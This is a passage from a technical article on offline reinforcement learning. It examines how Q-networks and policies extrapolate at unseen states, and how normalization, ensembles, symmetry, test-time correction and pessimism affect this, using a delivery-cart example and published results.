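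For the two lines, reversion would give the opposite answer to linear extrapolation. If the recorded states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average values are 1.1 for walking pace and 0.75 for full speed, so a network that reverts to these averages on the ramp still ranks walking pace higher.

But the averages can also rank actions wrongly. A Q-network learns an action's value mainly from the states where somebody took that action. Suppose the drivers accelerated only in clear corridors, where the average value was 12, and braked only near obstacles, where it was 4. A network that reverts to these averages on the ramp would rank accelerating above braking. Braking has the lower average because drivers braked in states that were already dangerous.

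Both applications are inferences. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning and other multi-step problems to future work. They also found inputs for which reversion fails, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and say they can't yet specify when to rely on it.

### Can both accounts be right?

Xu and colleagues moved away from the data by making inputs larger and larger along one direction, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the kind of input and kept its size limited. The pixels in a noisy photograph still lie between black and white, and Kang and colleagues' theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1.

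The simplified network in their theory makes the connection clearer. Apart from a bias $b$ at the end, it has no constants. ReLU units double their output when their input doubles, so the whole network does the same, and along the direction of an input $x$ the prediction is:

$$f(cx) + b = c\,f(x) + b \qquad \text{for any } c > 0$$

This is a straight line in $c$, as Xu and colleagues found. Kang and colleagues add that the slope $f(x)$ tends to be small if the direction is unfamiliar.

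Suppose $b = 0.9$ and the slope in an unfamiliar direction is 0.02. At an ordinary input size of 1, the prediction is 0.92, close to $b$. At a size of 79, the rescaled tilt that TD3+BC's actor received in the ramp example, the prediction is $0.9 + 0.02 \times 79 = 2.48$.

So a cart that detects the ramp with a camera might get values close to the averages, while a cart with a tilt sensor might get values from a line extended far beyond the data. Neither group tested this. Real networks also have bias terms in every layer, so their predictions become linear only at some distance. The combination is plausible, but whether a particular Q-network ranks a cautious action first at a particular unseen state has to be measured.

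### Layer normalization limits the size

Layer normalization, a common change to the critic, prevents its predictions from growing linearly without limit as states get farther from the data. It rescales a layer's outputs for each input to a fixed mean and spread, so the next layer receives numbers of ordinary size however large the outputs were before rescaling.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, derive a limit for any state and action. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the normalized output of the last hidden layer and $w$ the weights of the final layer. Then:

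$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

The last step assumes that the normalized vector has length at most 1. The usual normalization instead gives the $n$ units a variance of 1, so the vector has length $\sqrt{n}$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|$. With 256 units, the bound is 16 times larger but still finite.

In a small test, Ball and colleagues trained networks on points from a circle to predict each point's distance from the center. Outside the circle, the plain network's predictions kept growing, while the normalized network's leveled off. They wanted this leveling off for an agent that keeps learning online, and they saw it as an advantage that normalization doesn't discourage such an agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

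Ziomek and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. One normalization layer anywhere in the network is enough to bound the predictions, whatever the training data. Without one, some datasets make predictions grow without limit. In their experiments on three one-dimensional functions, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalized networks soon leveled off. But the proven bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and they acknowledge that it may be loose.

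Limiting the size of the values doesn't determine which action has the higher value. If both lines level off at the edge of the data, walking pace keeps the higher value, 1.2 against 1.0. If they level off only at $s = 2$, full speed has the higher value from there on, 1.5 against 1.4. The loss at recorded states is the same in both cases.

The direct evidence on ranking is about actions. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions averaged 60 to 80% of the largest possible size, but the actions with the highest Q-values almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range, even with layer normalization. The same could happen with states, but that is an extrapolation.

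*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding normalization to TD3+BC's critic made learning faster and more stable on two robot datasets. This isn't evidence about values on the ramp, because the Bellman backup doesn't use them. Shimizu and colleagues report that normalization could not reproduce the benefit of SCQ's explicit penalty on distant actions.

### Disagreement between networks

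Another approach trains several Q-networks from different random starting weights and treats disagreement between their estimates as a sign that the estimates may be unreliable. Training brings the estimates closer together at inputs in the dataset, but they can differ elsewhere. Taking the lowest estimate, or subtracting a multiple of the spread, lowers the value most where the networks disagree most. *WOMBET* (2026), a method for carrying experience over to a new environment, uses layer normalization and also takes the minimum over several critics to keep values low for state-action pairs outside the offline data.

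The evidence for this also concerns actions more than states. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) compares how much the networks disagree on random actions with how much they disagree on recorded ones. Larger training batches raised this ratio up to a point, and layer normalization allowed it to keep rising, which gave strong results with 25 networks. The signal isn't always strong enough, though. In an earlier experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues with four and ten networks, agreement failed to keep the policy near expert actions.

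The background to Weltevrede and colleagues' proofs includes a formula for the spread in infinitely wide networks. The formula uses the positions of the training inputs but not their targets, so the spread can show that a state is unfamiliar but not whether it is dangerous.

The spread may not help rank the actions either. In the infinite-width theory, if a network has one output per action and is trained on targets for all actions at every recorded state, all its outputs have the same spread at a given state. If the average estimates on the ramp are 6 for braking and 7 for accelerating, with a spread of 5 for both, subtracting twice the spread gives $-4$ and $-3$, so accelerating still ranks first.

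Q-learning trains each action mostly at the states where it was recorded, so in practice the spreads will differ between actions. At a state far from all the data, though, no action has been trained nearby, and the differences may be small. Disagreement would then be more useful for giving the ramp a low value at the junction than for choosing an action on the ramp.

### When the shape of the pessimism matters

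Weltevrede and colleagues asked what happens when an agent trained on targets that are deliberately too low faces a new variant of its task. They used a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder sits on a circle and whose hand has to reach the center. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested at 100 other angles.

The first experiment used no offline algorithm, so that the effect of pessimistic values could be separated from the way an algorithm arrives at them. It started with near-optimal Q-values, lowered them in a controlled way, and trained a network with squared error to reproduce these targets at the states a near-optimal policy visits. The level of pessimism, $\eta$, is the largest amount by which any target falls below the true value.

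Rotating the whole setup doesn't change what the arm should do relative to its own position. Targets are symmetric if they have the same values in all four training positions.

**Theorem 1** concerns symmetric targets. If the best action's target exceeds that of every inferior action by a large enough margin, an infinitely wide network will, with high probability, also lead to optimal actions in the new positions. The theorem's required margin doesn't depend on $\eta$. The proof bounds how much the network's output can differ between a training position and a new one, and the margin must be wide enough that this difference can't change the ranking of the actions.

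Theorem 2 shows that mild pessimism can be worse than extreme pessimism. For some tasks, two sets of targets both lead to optimal behavior in training, but the milder set fails in testing with high probability, while the more pessimistic set still leads to optimal behavior.

The proof uses a simple task. The agent starts at some angle on a circle. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward $r$. Actions 2 and 3 do nothing and earn nothing, so their true value is $\gamma r$, the reward one step later. With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the asymmetric targets are:

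| Starting angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

No target is above the true value, and action 1 is best in every row. From one row to the next, the values of actions 2 and 3 move a quarter of the way around their own circle. At 45 degrees, a network that continues this movement smoothly predicts $\gamma r + 0.21\eta$ for action 3, or about 1.11. This is higher than the value of 1 for action 1, so the agent keeps picking action 3 and never earns anything. The network overestimates action 3 at a state between two training states, even though no target was too high.

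Both proofs share a step that doesn't hold as written. To make the required margin independent of $\eta$, Weltevrede and colleagues replace the size of the pessimistic targets with the size of the true values, reasoning that pessimistic values are never higher. But a target of $-100$ is lower than a true value of 5 and has twenty times its absolute value. The required margin can therefore grow with $\eta$. The claims may still be right in many cases, particularly if more pessimism also widens the margin, but the support for "arbitrarily large" pessimism comes mainly from the experiment.

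### The reacher results

The table shows the average return over 50 training runs on the arm task, on a scale where 1 is about the best possible.

| Pessimism $\eta$ | Symmetric targets, training | Symmetric targets, test | Asymmetric targets, training | Asymmetric targets, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
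| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At a pessimism of 10, about ten times the highest possible return, the network trained on symmetric targets still earns 0.99 in new positions, while the one trained on asymmetric targets earns 0.23. This is strong evidence that very low values alone don't prevent good behavior in new variants.

The gap between 0.99 and 0.23 overstates the harm from asymmetry, though. At that level, the network with asymmetric targets scores only 0.51 in the training positions, so it also fails at the original task. The row for $\eta = 1$ is a cleaner comparison because both networks are perfect in training. In testing, the network with asymmetric targets scores 0.68 and the other scores 0.99.

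The symmetric and asymmetric targets differ in more than symmetry. The symmetric targets subtract $\eta$ from every inferior action, so more pessimism also widens the best action's lead. The asymmetric targets rotate the values of only two of the nine actions and lower the other inferior ones by just 0.01. The wider lead probably explains much of the rise from 0.76 to 0.99 with symmetric targets. Compared with the 0.76 that both kinds of target reach at $\eta = 0.01$, asymmetry lowers the result by 0.03 at $\eta = 0.1$ and by 0.08 at $\eta = 1$.

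The symmetric case also assumes that somebody knows which action is best and lowers the values of all the others. An offline algorithm lowers the values of actions that the data don't support, so which values it lowers depends on how the drivers drove. If they took the left side in one wing of the hospital and the right side in another, the values will differ between wings that are otherwise identical.

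### Adding the symmetry by hand

Weltevrede and colleagues then ran IQL and CQL on ten recordings from a single shoulder position. The recordings came from an expert, from an agent that acted at random 60% of the time ("suboptimal"), or half from each ("mixed"). One remedy was data augmentation, which adds copies of the data rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Another was a consistency loss, an extra term that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an original state and a rotated copy. They changed the value network for CQL and the policy network for IQL.

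| Algorithm and data | No change | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The consistency loss and rotated copies both improved the test return in every case. The consistency loss did much better than rotated copies for IQL on the two weaker datasets, but for CQL its advantage is clear only on expert data. The conclusion that consistency works best therefore rests mainly on results for the policy network, and the choice between the two seems to matter less for a value network.

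Applying the remedies to IQL's value networks alone had almost no effect, with test returns between 0.30 and 0.55. IQL's policy learns from those values only at the recorded states, and only the policy chooses actions after training, so better values at unseen states don't help the agent.

Unlike CQL's penalty, the consistency loss applies to states that no recording contains, because somebody knows in advance that a rotated state should have the same values as the original. Weltevrede and colleagues name this need for prior knowledge as a limit of their method. They also point out that the theory assumes infinite width and that they tested only one simulated task with two algorithms. The task is a fairly easy test of unseen states, since every test angle lies within 45 degrees of a training angle or a rotated copy of one.

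Other kinds of augmentation also stay close to the data. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, create new transitions by interpolating between a recorded state and its nearest neighbor. They limit the method to neighbors because their bound on the error grows with the distance between the original and the synthetic state. Interpolation can fill gaps between floors of steepness 0.4 and 0.6, but it can't supply a value for the ramp at $s = 3$, which neither lies between two recorded floors nor is a rotation of one.

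## What the policy does at unseen states

A wrong Q-value on the ramp does harm only if the cart uses it to choose an action. Some agents compute Q-values when they act and take the action with the highest one, so the Q-network's errors affect what they do on the ramp. Others use an actor, which outputs an action without using the Q-network but makes its own errors there.

### Errors from the critic and errors from the actor

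In the example with two lines, an agent that maximizes the extrapolated Q-values takes the ramp at full speed. CQL can choose actions this way when the list of actions is short, as in a video game. Correcting the two Q-values on the ramp would correct the action.

With continuous actions, CQL trains an actor, as TD3+BC and IQL do. Suppose the action is a speed between 0 and 1, and the drivers went at 0.3 on flat floors and at 0.5 on the steepest recorded ones, where $s = 1$. An actor that continues this trend in a straight line outputs $0.3 + 0.2s$, which is 0.9 on the ramp at $s = 3$, although no driver went faster than 0.5. Correcting the Q-values on the ramp wouldn't change this output, because the actor doesn't use them. A limit on the output only stops the speed from exceeding 1.

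| How the agent chooses | Example | What determines the action on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value among all actions | CQL with a short list of actions | Extrapolated Q-values |
| Highest Q-value among proposed actions | BCQ | Extrapolated proposals, then extrapolated Q-values |
| Actor that imitates recorded actions | IQL | The actor's own extrapolation |
| Actor that climbs the Q-function | TD3+BC, CQL with continuous actions | The actor's own extrapolation |

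The speed of 0.9 came from imitation alone, without a value function. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem in policies that imitate recorded actions to reach a given goal. These policies struggle when no recording connects the starting state to the goal, even if the data contains both.

The actor's last layer can also cause errors by itself. On the simulated arm, Weltevrede and colleagues tried a weaker version of their consistency loss on IQL's actor, matching only the last hidden layer instead of the output. On the half-expert dataset, this gave a test return of 0.67, about the same as adding rotated copies and far below the 0.96 from matching the output. They attribute the gap to the final layer, which never trains on rotated states in the weaker version and so can still turn similar features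 into different actions. On expert data, the two versions scored about the same.

### Copying recorded actions or climbing the value function

Actors differ in how they learn from the values. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained value functions first and then extracted policies from the same function in three ways:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is IQL's own weighted imitation of recorded actions.
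- DDPG+BC maximizes $Q(s,\mu(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a|s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ the recorded one. This is almost TD3+BC's actor objective, except that a larger $\alpha$ now means more imitation.
- SfBC draws up to 64 actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value, much like BCQ without the perturbation network.

The comparison covered eight environments and 15,488 runs. The table gives the results with IQL's value function, averaged over different amounts of training data.

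| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Including the runs with other value functions, DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings, all but the camera-based arm with IQL. The gap was widest on the exploratory datasets, which were collected by a program moving around without a task and contained few good actions.

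Park and colleagues suggest three reasons that AWR can do worse than DDPG+BC. First, AWR can only average recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can move past them when the Q-function increases in that direction. Second, when the advantage is weighted heavily, AWR learns from few examples, since an action with weight $e^{10}$ has about 3,000 times the influence of one with weight $e^2$. This led to severe overfitting on a small maze dataset. Third, every AWR weight is positive, so if each state occurs only once, a large enough network can memorize every recorded action, good or bad, and end up with plain imitation.

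The advice to always use DDPG+BC goes too far. Choi and colleagues extracted policies from IQL's values on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah. At the same nominal strength, a gradient-based actor failed, while AWR kept a high return. They caution that equal nominal strength doesn't mean equal movement away from the data, so the gradient-based actor might have worked at a gentler setting. Still, with expert data, following the Q-function's gradient offers little gain and considerable risk.

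Neither method trains the actor on the ramp. AWR stays within the range of recorded actions only at states like the recorded ones, where its output is an average with positive weights, so the first of the three reasons does not make it the safer choice on the ramp. The speed of 0.9 there is $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.3$, and the negative weight takes it outside the range.

Climbing the Q-function at recorded states can push the extrapolated action further out. If it raises the corridor speeds from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.35 and 0.65, the same straight line gives 1.25 on the ramp, which the speed limit cuts to 1. Before the cut, the ramp speed rises by 0.35, while the corridor speeds rise by at most 0.15. A Q-function that favors slower driving would shift the ramp speed the other way. On the exploratory walker task, Park and colleagues found that AWR's test-time actions clustered near zero and DDPG+BC's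 were more spread out, but their plot didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar states.

### Measuring the policy's error where it goes

Their main experiment on unseen states asks where an offline policy's mistakes lie. Park and colleagues compared the policy $\pi$ with an expert policy $\pi^*$ by the mean squared error (MSE) between their actions, over three sets of states:

$$\text{Training MSE} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

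$$\text{Validation MSE} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

$$\text{Evaluation MSE} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

The training set held 95% of the recordings and the validation set held the other 5%, so validation states are new but of the same kind as the training states. The distribution $p^\pi$ covers the states that the policy visits when it runs, and these may be far from any recorded state.

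They used six D4RL tasks: two in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze, one with a robot arm in a kitchen, and three in which a robot hand turns a pen, uses a hammer or opens a door. On each task they trained an IQL agent offline for 500,000 or a million steps, then trained it online until it had taken two million steps in total. For the robot hand, they used the expert that came with the benchmark. For the mazes and the kitchen, they trained their own experts until performance stopped improving. The maze experts practiced from arbitrary places in the maze so that they would learn to act off the usual route.

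During practice, the evaluation error fell in many of the environments, while the training and validation errors often didn't change. The evaluation error also predicted the return best of the three. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as the data allow at familiar states, and that performance depends mostly on how the policy generalizes to the states it visits.

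The result is good evidence that the return did not rise because of better actions at recorded states. It is weaker evidence on two other points. Validation error can stay flat at a high level. The new experience also comes from the states the agent now visits, so practice gave the agent little training that would improve its actions elsewhere.

The evaluation error can fall without any improvement at unseen states, because the visited states change with the policy. Suppose the cart spends 10% of its time on the ramp, where its error is 1, and the rest in corridors, where its error is 0.1. The evaluation error is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If practice teaches it to stay off the ramp, the error drops to 0.1, although the cart would still act just as badly there. The experiment doesn't distinguish avoiding unfamiliar states from acting better in them.

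Squared distance from an expert's action is also an imperfect measure of how good an action is. At the pillar in the corridor, an expert might steer 0.6 to pass on the right. A policy that steers $-0.6$ passes safely on the left but has an error of 1.44, while one that steers 0 hits the pillar and has an error of 0.36. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a state can have several good actions, but report that the evaluation error still tracked the return closely.

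A smaller experiment in the same work isolates generalization better. They trained two imitation policies on the same maze data, with the robot's position encoded in two ways. One policy received the plain $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The other received 32 numbers for each coordinate, of the form

$$\tilde{x}_i = \tanh\left(\frac{x - x_i}{\delta}\right)$$

where the points $x_i$ are spread evenly across the maze and $\delta$ is the distance between neighboring points. Each number changes mainly while the robot is near its point $x_i$, so the encoding works like a set of soft bins. Both encodings contain the same information, and the two policies had almost identical training and validation errors. Yet the policy with the soft bins had a much lower evaluation error and a much better score. So two policies that look equally good on every recorded kind of state can act very differently once they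 run, and no test on held-out recordings would have revealed it.

Park and colleagues also collected recordings from experts with different amounts of random noise in their actions, for the maze with any goal and the pen task. Noisier recordings contain worse actions but cover more states, and performance generally improved with the wider coverage. By the same reasoning, the cart should learn a better policy from a driver who sometimes swerves than from one who never leaves the middle of the corridor.

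### Correcting the action at test time

If the policy is weak at the states it visits, one can adjust it there. Park and colleagues propose two ways, both of which leave the Q-network as it was at the end of offline training. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) moves each action a little in the direction that raises the Q-value before the agent executes it:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

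Test-time training (TTT) changes the actor itself while it runs. It keeps updating the policy on a mixture of recorded states and newly visited ones, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\mu^\pi(s)) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\text{off}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the difference between the new policy and the offline policy $\pi^{\text{off}}$. A larger $\beta$ changes the action more in OPEX but changes the policy less in TTT.

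These corrections depend on how the Q-network extrapolates. Suppose OPEX is applied on the ramp, where walking pace is a speed of 0.3 and the Q-value rises linearly from 1.6 at that speed to 2.0 at full speed. The slope is $0.4/0.7 = 0.57$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value used for the mazes, OPEX speeds up a cart about to move at 0.3 to 0.47. If the network had instead reverted to its average values on the ramp, 1.1 for walking pace and 0.75 for full speed, the slope would be $-0.5$ and the cart would slow to 0.15.

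TTT has the same weakness. It uses no rewards from the new states, so the cart hitting a wall does not change the Q-network's estimate. The penalty keeps the policy close to $\pi^{\text{off}}$, but $\pi^{\text{off}}$ is also extrapolating on the ramp.

On many of the eight tasks tested, both corrections beat plain IQL and SfBC, often by a wide margin. The Q-network evidently contained useful information at the states these agents visited that the actor had not learned. Some of the gain may come from familiar states, because the IQL agents used AWR, which leaves much of the value function unused there too. The results were sensitive to the step size. The $\beta$ for OPEX ranged from 0.0003 for the kitchen to 1 for the exploratory datasets, and someone with only a fixed dataset would have no safe way to find the right value.

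Both corrections raise the return by relying on the Q-network at unfamiliar states. Neither is cautious, because neither includes a term for uncertainty or for the worst plausible outcome. OPEX takes a larger step where the Q-function is steeper, though a steep slope far from the data may result from an error. Park and colleagues describe their focus on generalization as contrary to the field's prevailing pessimism.

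### Where CQL and TD3+BC agents end up

Pessimism at recorded states does not always keep an agent near them. Mao and colleagues took policies trained on a D4RL HalfCheetah dataset, which contains recordings from a half-trained policy and an expert, and plotted the states they visit over the states in the dataset. They also estimated how good each state is by training TD3 in the environment until it converged.

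Policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC both reached states outside the data, some with extremely low values. The paper's own method, which trains the policy to steer back toward recorded states with high values, stayed almost entirely inside the data and avoided the low-value areas.

The values here are optimal values, the return the best policy would get from that state onward. A low value therefore shows that the agent reached a state from which even an expert would earn little, but not whether the agent then took the best available action. In the cart example, the value would be low because the cart is on a dangerous ramp, whether or not it then accelerates down it.

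The evidence is also limited to one dataset, and the plots show where the agents went but not what share of their time they spent there or why they left the data each time. If the optimal values come from TD3's critic, they are estimates too, and may be inaccurate at unusual postures that the online agent seldom reached. The comparison still shows that an agent trained with CQL's penalty or TD3+BC's imitation term can leave the data.

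### New levels and new instructions

In D4RL, the agent trains and runs in the same environment, so it meets unseen states only incidentally. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) made unseen states routine by using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels on demand. New levels have different layouts, backgrounds and movements but the same scoring. The agents learned from recordings of 200 levels. The researchers chose settings by running agents on 50 other levels, then tested on 100 levels that no agent had seen.

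One study compared plain imitation with BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer-based imitation methods, one of which also takes a target return as input. When the data were a million steps recorded from an expert, plain imitation scored highest on both training and test levels. This is unsurprising, since copying an expert is hard to beat. But imitation also scored highest on a dataset that mixed the expert's steps with those of a policy half as good, where offline RL methods should benefit from distinguishing good actions from bad. Every offline method, including imitation, did worse than an agent that had learned by playing.

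To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level. With mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat imitation on most games, as earlier work had found. So the algorithms worked, but they lost their advantage when the data came from many levels.

Imitation was ahead on the training levels as well as the test levels, and with mixed data the average drop from training to test levels was similar for all methods, so these results don't prove that conservative methods break down at unseen states. Mediratta and colleagues infer that imitation learns better from varied recordings. Much of the difference may therefore arise while the methods are fitting familiar states.

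They also suggest in an appendix that offline reinforcement learning is "risk-averse", avoiding actions not encountered in training and so falling back on poor policies at unfamiliar states, while imitation picks the action that suits the most similar recorded state. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the mechanism well. BCQ and CQL restrict actions at recorded states, and a new level has no recorded actions from which to tell which ones are unfamiliar. If anything, imitation stays closer to recorded behavior than BCQ and CQL do.

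Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. With the total fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 clearly improved every method's results on new levels, while results on training levels changed little. Going from one to ten million steps on the same 200 levels improved results only slightly. This is expected from the guarantees for new environments, where one part of the loss shrinks only as the number of training environments grows.

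The second test was WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products, in which an agent has to find and buy an item that matches a written request. The training data came from people carrying out 398 requests, and the test used 500 new ones. Imitation scored higher than BCQ and CQL on both the training requests and the new ones. In WebShop the state is a page of text and the reward depends on the request, so the result isn't specific to video games.

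### Results that point the other way

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better than imitation when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy, and identified conditions under which it should do better even with expert data. This fits the single-level results but does not show what happens on new levels.

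*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained teams of agents on recordings from several tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. In each of four environments, the best method was an offline reinforcement learning method rather than imitation, either a version of CQL or an algorithm called Oryx. Oryx was best over all test tasks together. CQL did worse in the two environments where most recordings came from experts.

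The two studies differ in the number of agents, the network architecture and the kind of data, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Data quality can't explain the whole disagreement, since imitation also won on Procgen's mixed dataset. Together, the studies suggest that imitation doesn't always lead on new tasks, and that Mediratta and colleagues showed the weakness of particular algorithms on particular benchmarks.

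### What average return can show about caution

All of these comparisons score agents by average return or success rate. If an agent's episodes take it through unseen states, as on a new Procgen level, a low return shows that it performs badly in those states or on the way to them. A high return is harder to interpret, because the average loss from unseen states is how often the agent enters them times how much it loses when it does.

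Suppose three carts make 100 deliveries each.

| Cart | Times on the ramp | Loss each time | Average loss per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Better at avoiding the ramp | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Better at acting on the ramp | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |

The cart that avoids the ramp has the best average, although it does the most damage once it is on the ramp. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that this cart handles unfamiliar states best.

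Even if every episode starts on the ramp, accelerating can have a higher average return than braking. Suppose accelerating gains 10 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the rest, while braking always yields 0. Accelerating then averages $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, but its worst outcome is $-100$, compared with 0 for braking.

WebShop, a real benchmark, shows the effect because its score gives partial credit for items that match some of the request. One imitation policy that Mediratta and colleagues used to collect data scored 59.9 out of 100. Fully correct purchases, made in 29.1% of cases, contributed 29.1 of those points, and partly correct ones contributed the other 30.8. An agent that bought nothing when in doubt would lose such points.

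On the training requests, BCQ had a slightly higher success rate than imitation but a lower score. Mediratta and colleagues take this to mean that BCQ buys only when it has high confidence, but they didn't measure confidence. On the new requests, imitation had the highest success rate as well as the highest score, so if BCQ was selective, this gave it no advantage there.

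## How pessimism keeps an agent away from unfamiliar states

Pessimism can keep the cart off the ramp. It lowers values at the edge of the data, and Bellman backups carry those low values back to the states that lead there, including the junction where the cart chooses its route.

### A low value spreads backward

Suppose the left turn at the junction leads into a side corridor that ends three steps later at a loading dock. A supervisor stopped every recording there, so the dataset contains no action at the dock. The algorithm gives the dock a value of $-10$, and no step earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state just before the dock is worth $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$, the state before that is worth $-8.1$, and turning left at the junction is worth $-7.29$. Going straight is worth 0, since it leads to a loop that the recordings cover completely. The cart therefore goes straight, even though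 the rewards are the same on both routes.

The low value does not spread back past the junction, because the backup uses the highest value available there, which is 0. Apart from discounting, it passes back through a state in full only if every recorded route from that state leads to the edge. Random transitions can pass back a fraction of it. If each step of the loop has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth $-10$, the loop's value satisfies $V = 0.9\,(0.99V - 0.1)$, which gives $-0.83$.

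Rewards along the way can outweigh the floor. If each step in the side corridor gave a reward of 3, turning left would have a return of $3 + 2.7 + 2.43 - 7.29 = 0.84$, and the cart would drive to the dock. The floor also has to be lower than the worst return available inside the data. If every step anywhere gave a reward of $-1$, circling the loop forever would have a return of $-10$, and turning left would have the same return, $-2.71 - 7.29 = -10$.

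The effect also weakens with distance, and the discount factor determines how fast. The table shows how much a floor of $-10$ counts at different distances.

| Steps to the edge | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7.29 | −9.70 |
| 20 | −1.22 | −8.18 |
| 100 | −0.0003 | −3.66 |

### Which methods have a floor

Pessimistic value iteration has an explicit floor on its value estimates, which Jin and colleagues set at 0. If every recorded reward were 0, the dock and the loop would have the same estimated value, so their version would not favor the loop.

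ATAC and PSPI, two actor-critic algorithms, get a floor from adversarial training. The critic looks for the lowest values that still fit the recorded transitions, and the actor maximizes those values. In ATAC, the critic for a policy $\pi$ is

$$f^\pi = \operatorname*{argmin}_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi,f)$$

The first term compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ measures how badly $f$ violates the Bellman equation on the data. The recordings don't determine a value for the dock, so the critic can lower it. To stay consistent with the recorded steps, the critic must then lower the side corridor's value too.

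BCQ, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL have no such floor, since they don't train values at states where a recording stops. If the network happens to output 5 at the dock, the estimated value of turning left is $0.729 \times 5 \approx 3.6$.

These methods use recorded actions as a proxy for recorded states, since one tends to lead to the other. The proxy is exact in a deterministic environment with complete recordings, but it fails at the side corridor. Turning left there is a recorded action, and so is each step after it until the cart reaches the dock, where the data run out. A restriction on actions checks one step at a time, while a floor value that spreads backward accounts for the rest of the route.

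### Staying in the data as an implicit constraint

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on deliberately wrong rewards and found that many still performed well. They call the cause a "survival instinct", by which they mean that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms favor policies that remain inside the data over the long run. Formally, such an algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote into it:

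$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^\pi(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_\mu}^\pi(d_0) \le 0, \qquad c_\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a) = 0]$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, which may be wrong, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\mu$ is the data distribution. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 for each state-action pair outside the data, so $V_{c_\mu}^\pi$ is the expected discounted number of steps the policy $\pi$ spends outside the data.

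Many reward functions match every reward recorded in a dataset but differ outside it. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if its policy performs only slightly worse than any well-covered policy under all of these reward functions at once, including those that go as low as $-R$ outside the data. One of these reward functions is the recorded reward minus a large penalty $\lambda$ for every step outside the data.

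Compare the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^\dagger$, the best policy that never leaves the data and so never pays the penalty. If the shortfall is at most $\mathcal{E}$, a simplified version of their proof runs:

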